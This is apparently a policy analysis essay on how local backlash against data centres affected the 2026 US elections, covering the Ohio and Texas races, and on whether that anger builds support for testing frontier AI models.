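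Ohio's Senate race offers the best evidence that data centres affected the vote. Sherrod Brown's campaign called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", and Brown won by 50 to 45 percent. Earlier in the year, the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee had described data centres as an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck", so Republicans also saw the issue as a liability before the election. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott reversed his support for data centres and announced a halt to new permits, but still lost. Voters may not have believed him, or they may have had other reasons to vote against him.

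### Whether the opposition extends to frontier models

Some of the opposition to data centres probably reflects wider worries about AI. CBS found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose local data centres, while those who expect it to help society are more open to them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that data centres represent wider fears about being replaced, losing a livelihood and paying more for energy. Candidates made the connection too. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a Democrat, attacked "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own product could cause human extinction.

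In August, however, people who objected to data centres because of water, noise or bills outnumbered those who mentioned AI itself by about four to one, assuming few people gave more than one reason. A company can deal with most of these complaints by paying for its own power, recycling its water or building somewhere else. None of those steps would make AI models safer, and testing models for safety would not reduce the electricity they need.

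Between the two Annenberg surveys, Republican opposition to local data centres rose much more than Republican demand for AI regulation. This suggests that anger about data centres does not easily turn into support for AI rules, although that demand had less room to rise because most Republicans already wanted the government to do more. The experiment with texts about AI's electricity use also suggests this.

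None of the 41 measures was about testing AI models, so the results cannot show whether local fights over data centres build support for testing. A pollster could get closer to an answer by asking the same people about a local data centre, a testing law and AI in general. If opponents of data centres were more likely to support testing than other people with the same view of AI, that would suggest the local fights add support. If not, the fights would only reveal a dislike of AI that advocates could appeal to in other ways.

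The backlash's benefit to Democrats may also become a problem for a cross-party coalition. Blue Rose reviewed experiments on more than 1,000 campaign videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did, so Democrats have good reason to keep using the issue against Republicans. Representative Greg Casar, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants the new majority to make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority, and Senator Ed Markey has promised many subpoenas. Republicans who might support model testing will find it harder to vote for if it looks like part of the same campaign.

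Republicans could also conclude that they should stop defending the industry. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist who works on technology, said after the election that the call to beat China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". *The year tech started losing* (Weigel, 2026) reported before the vote that data centres were making candidates of both parties sceptical of AI. Most were promising to protect towns, jobs and electricity bills. Advocates of frontier-model rules would still have to persuade them to also support testing models for dangerous capabilities.
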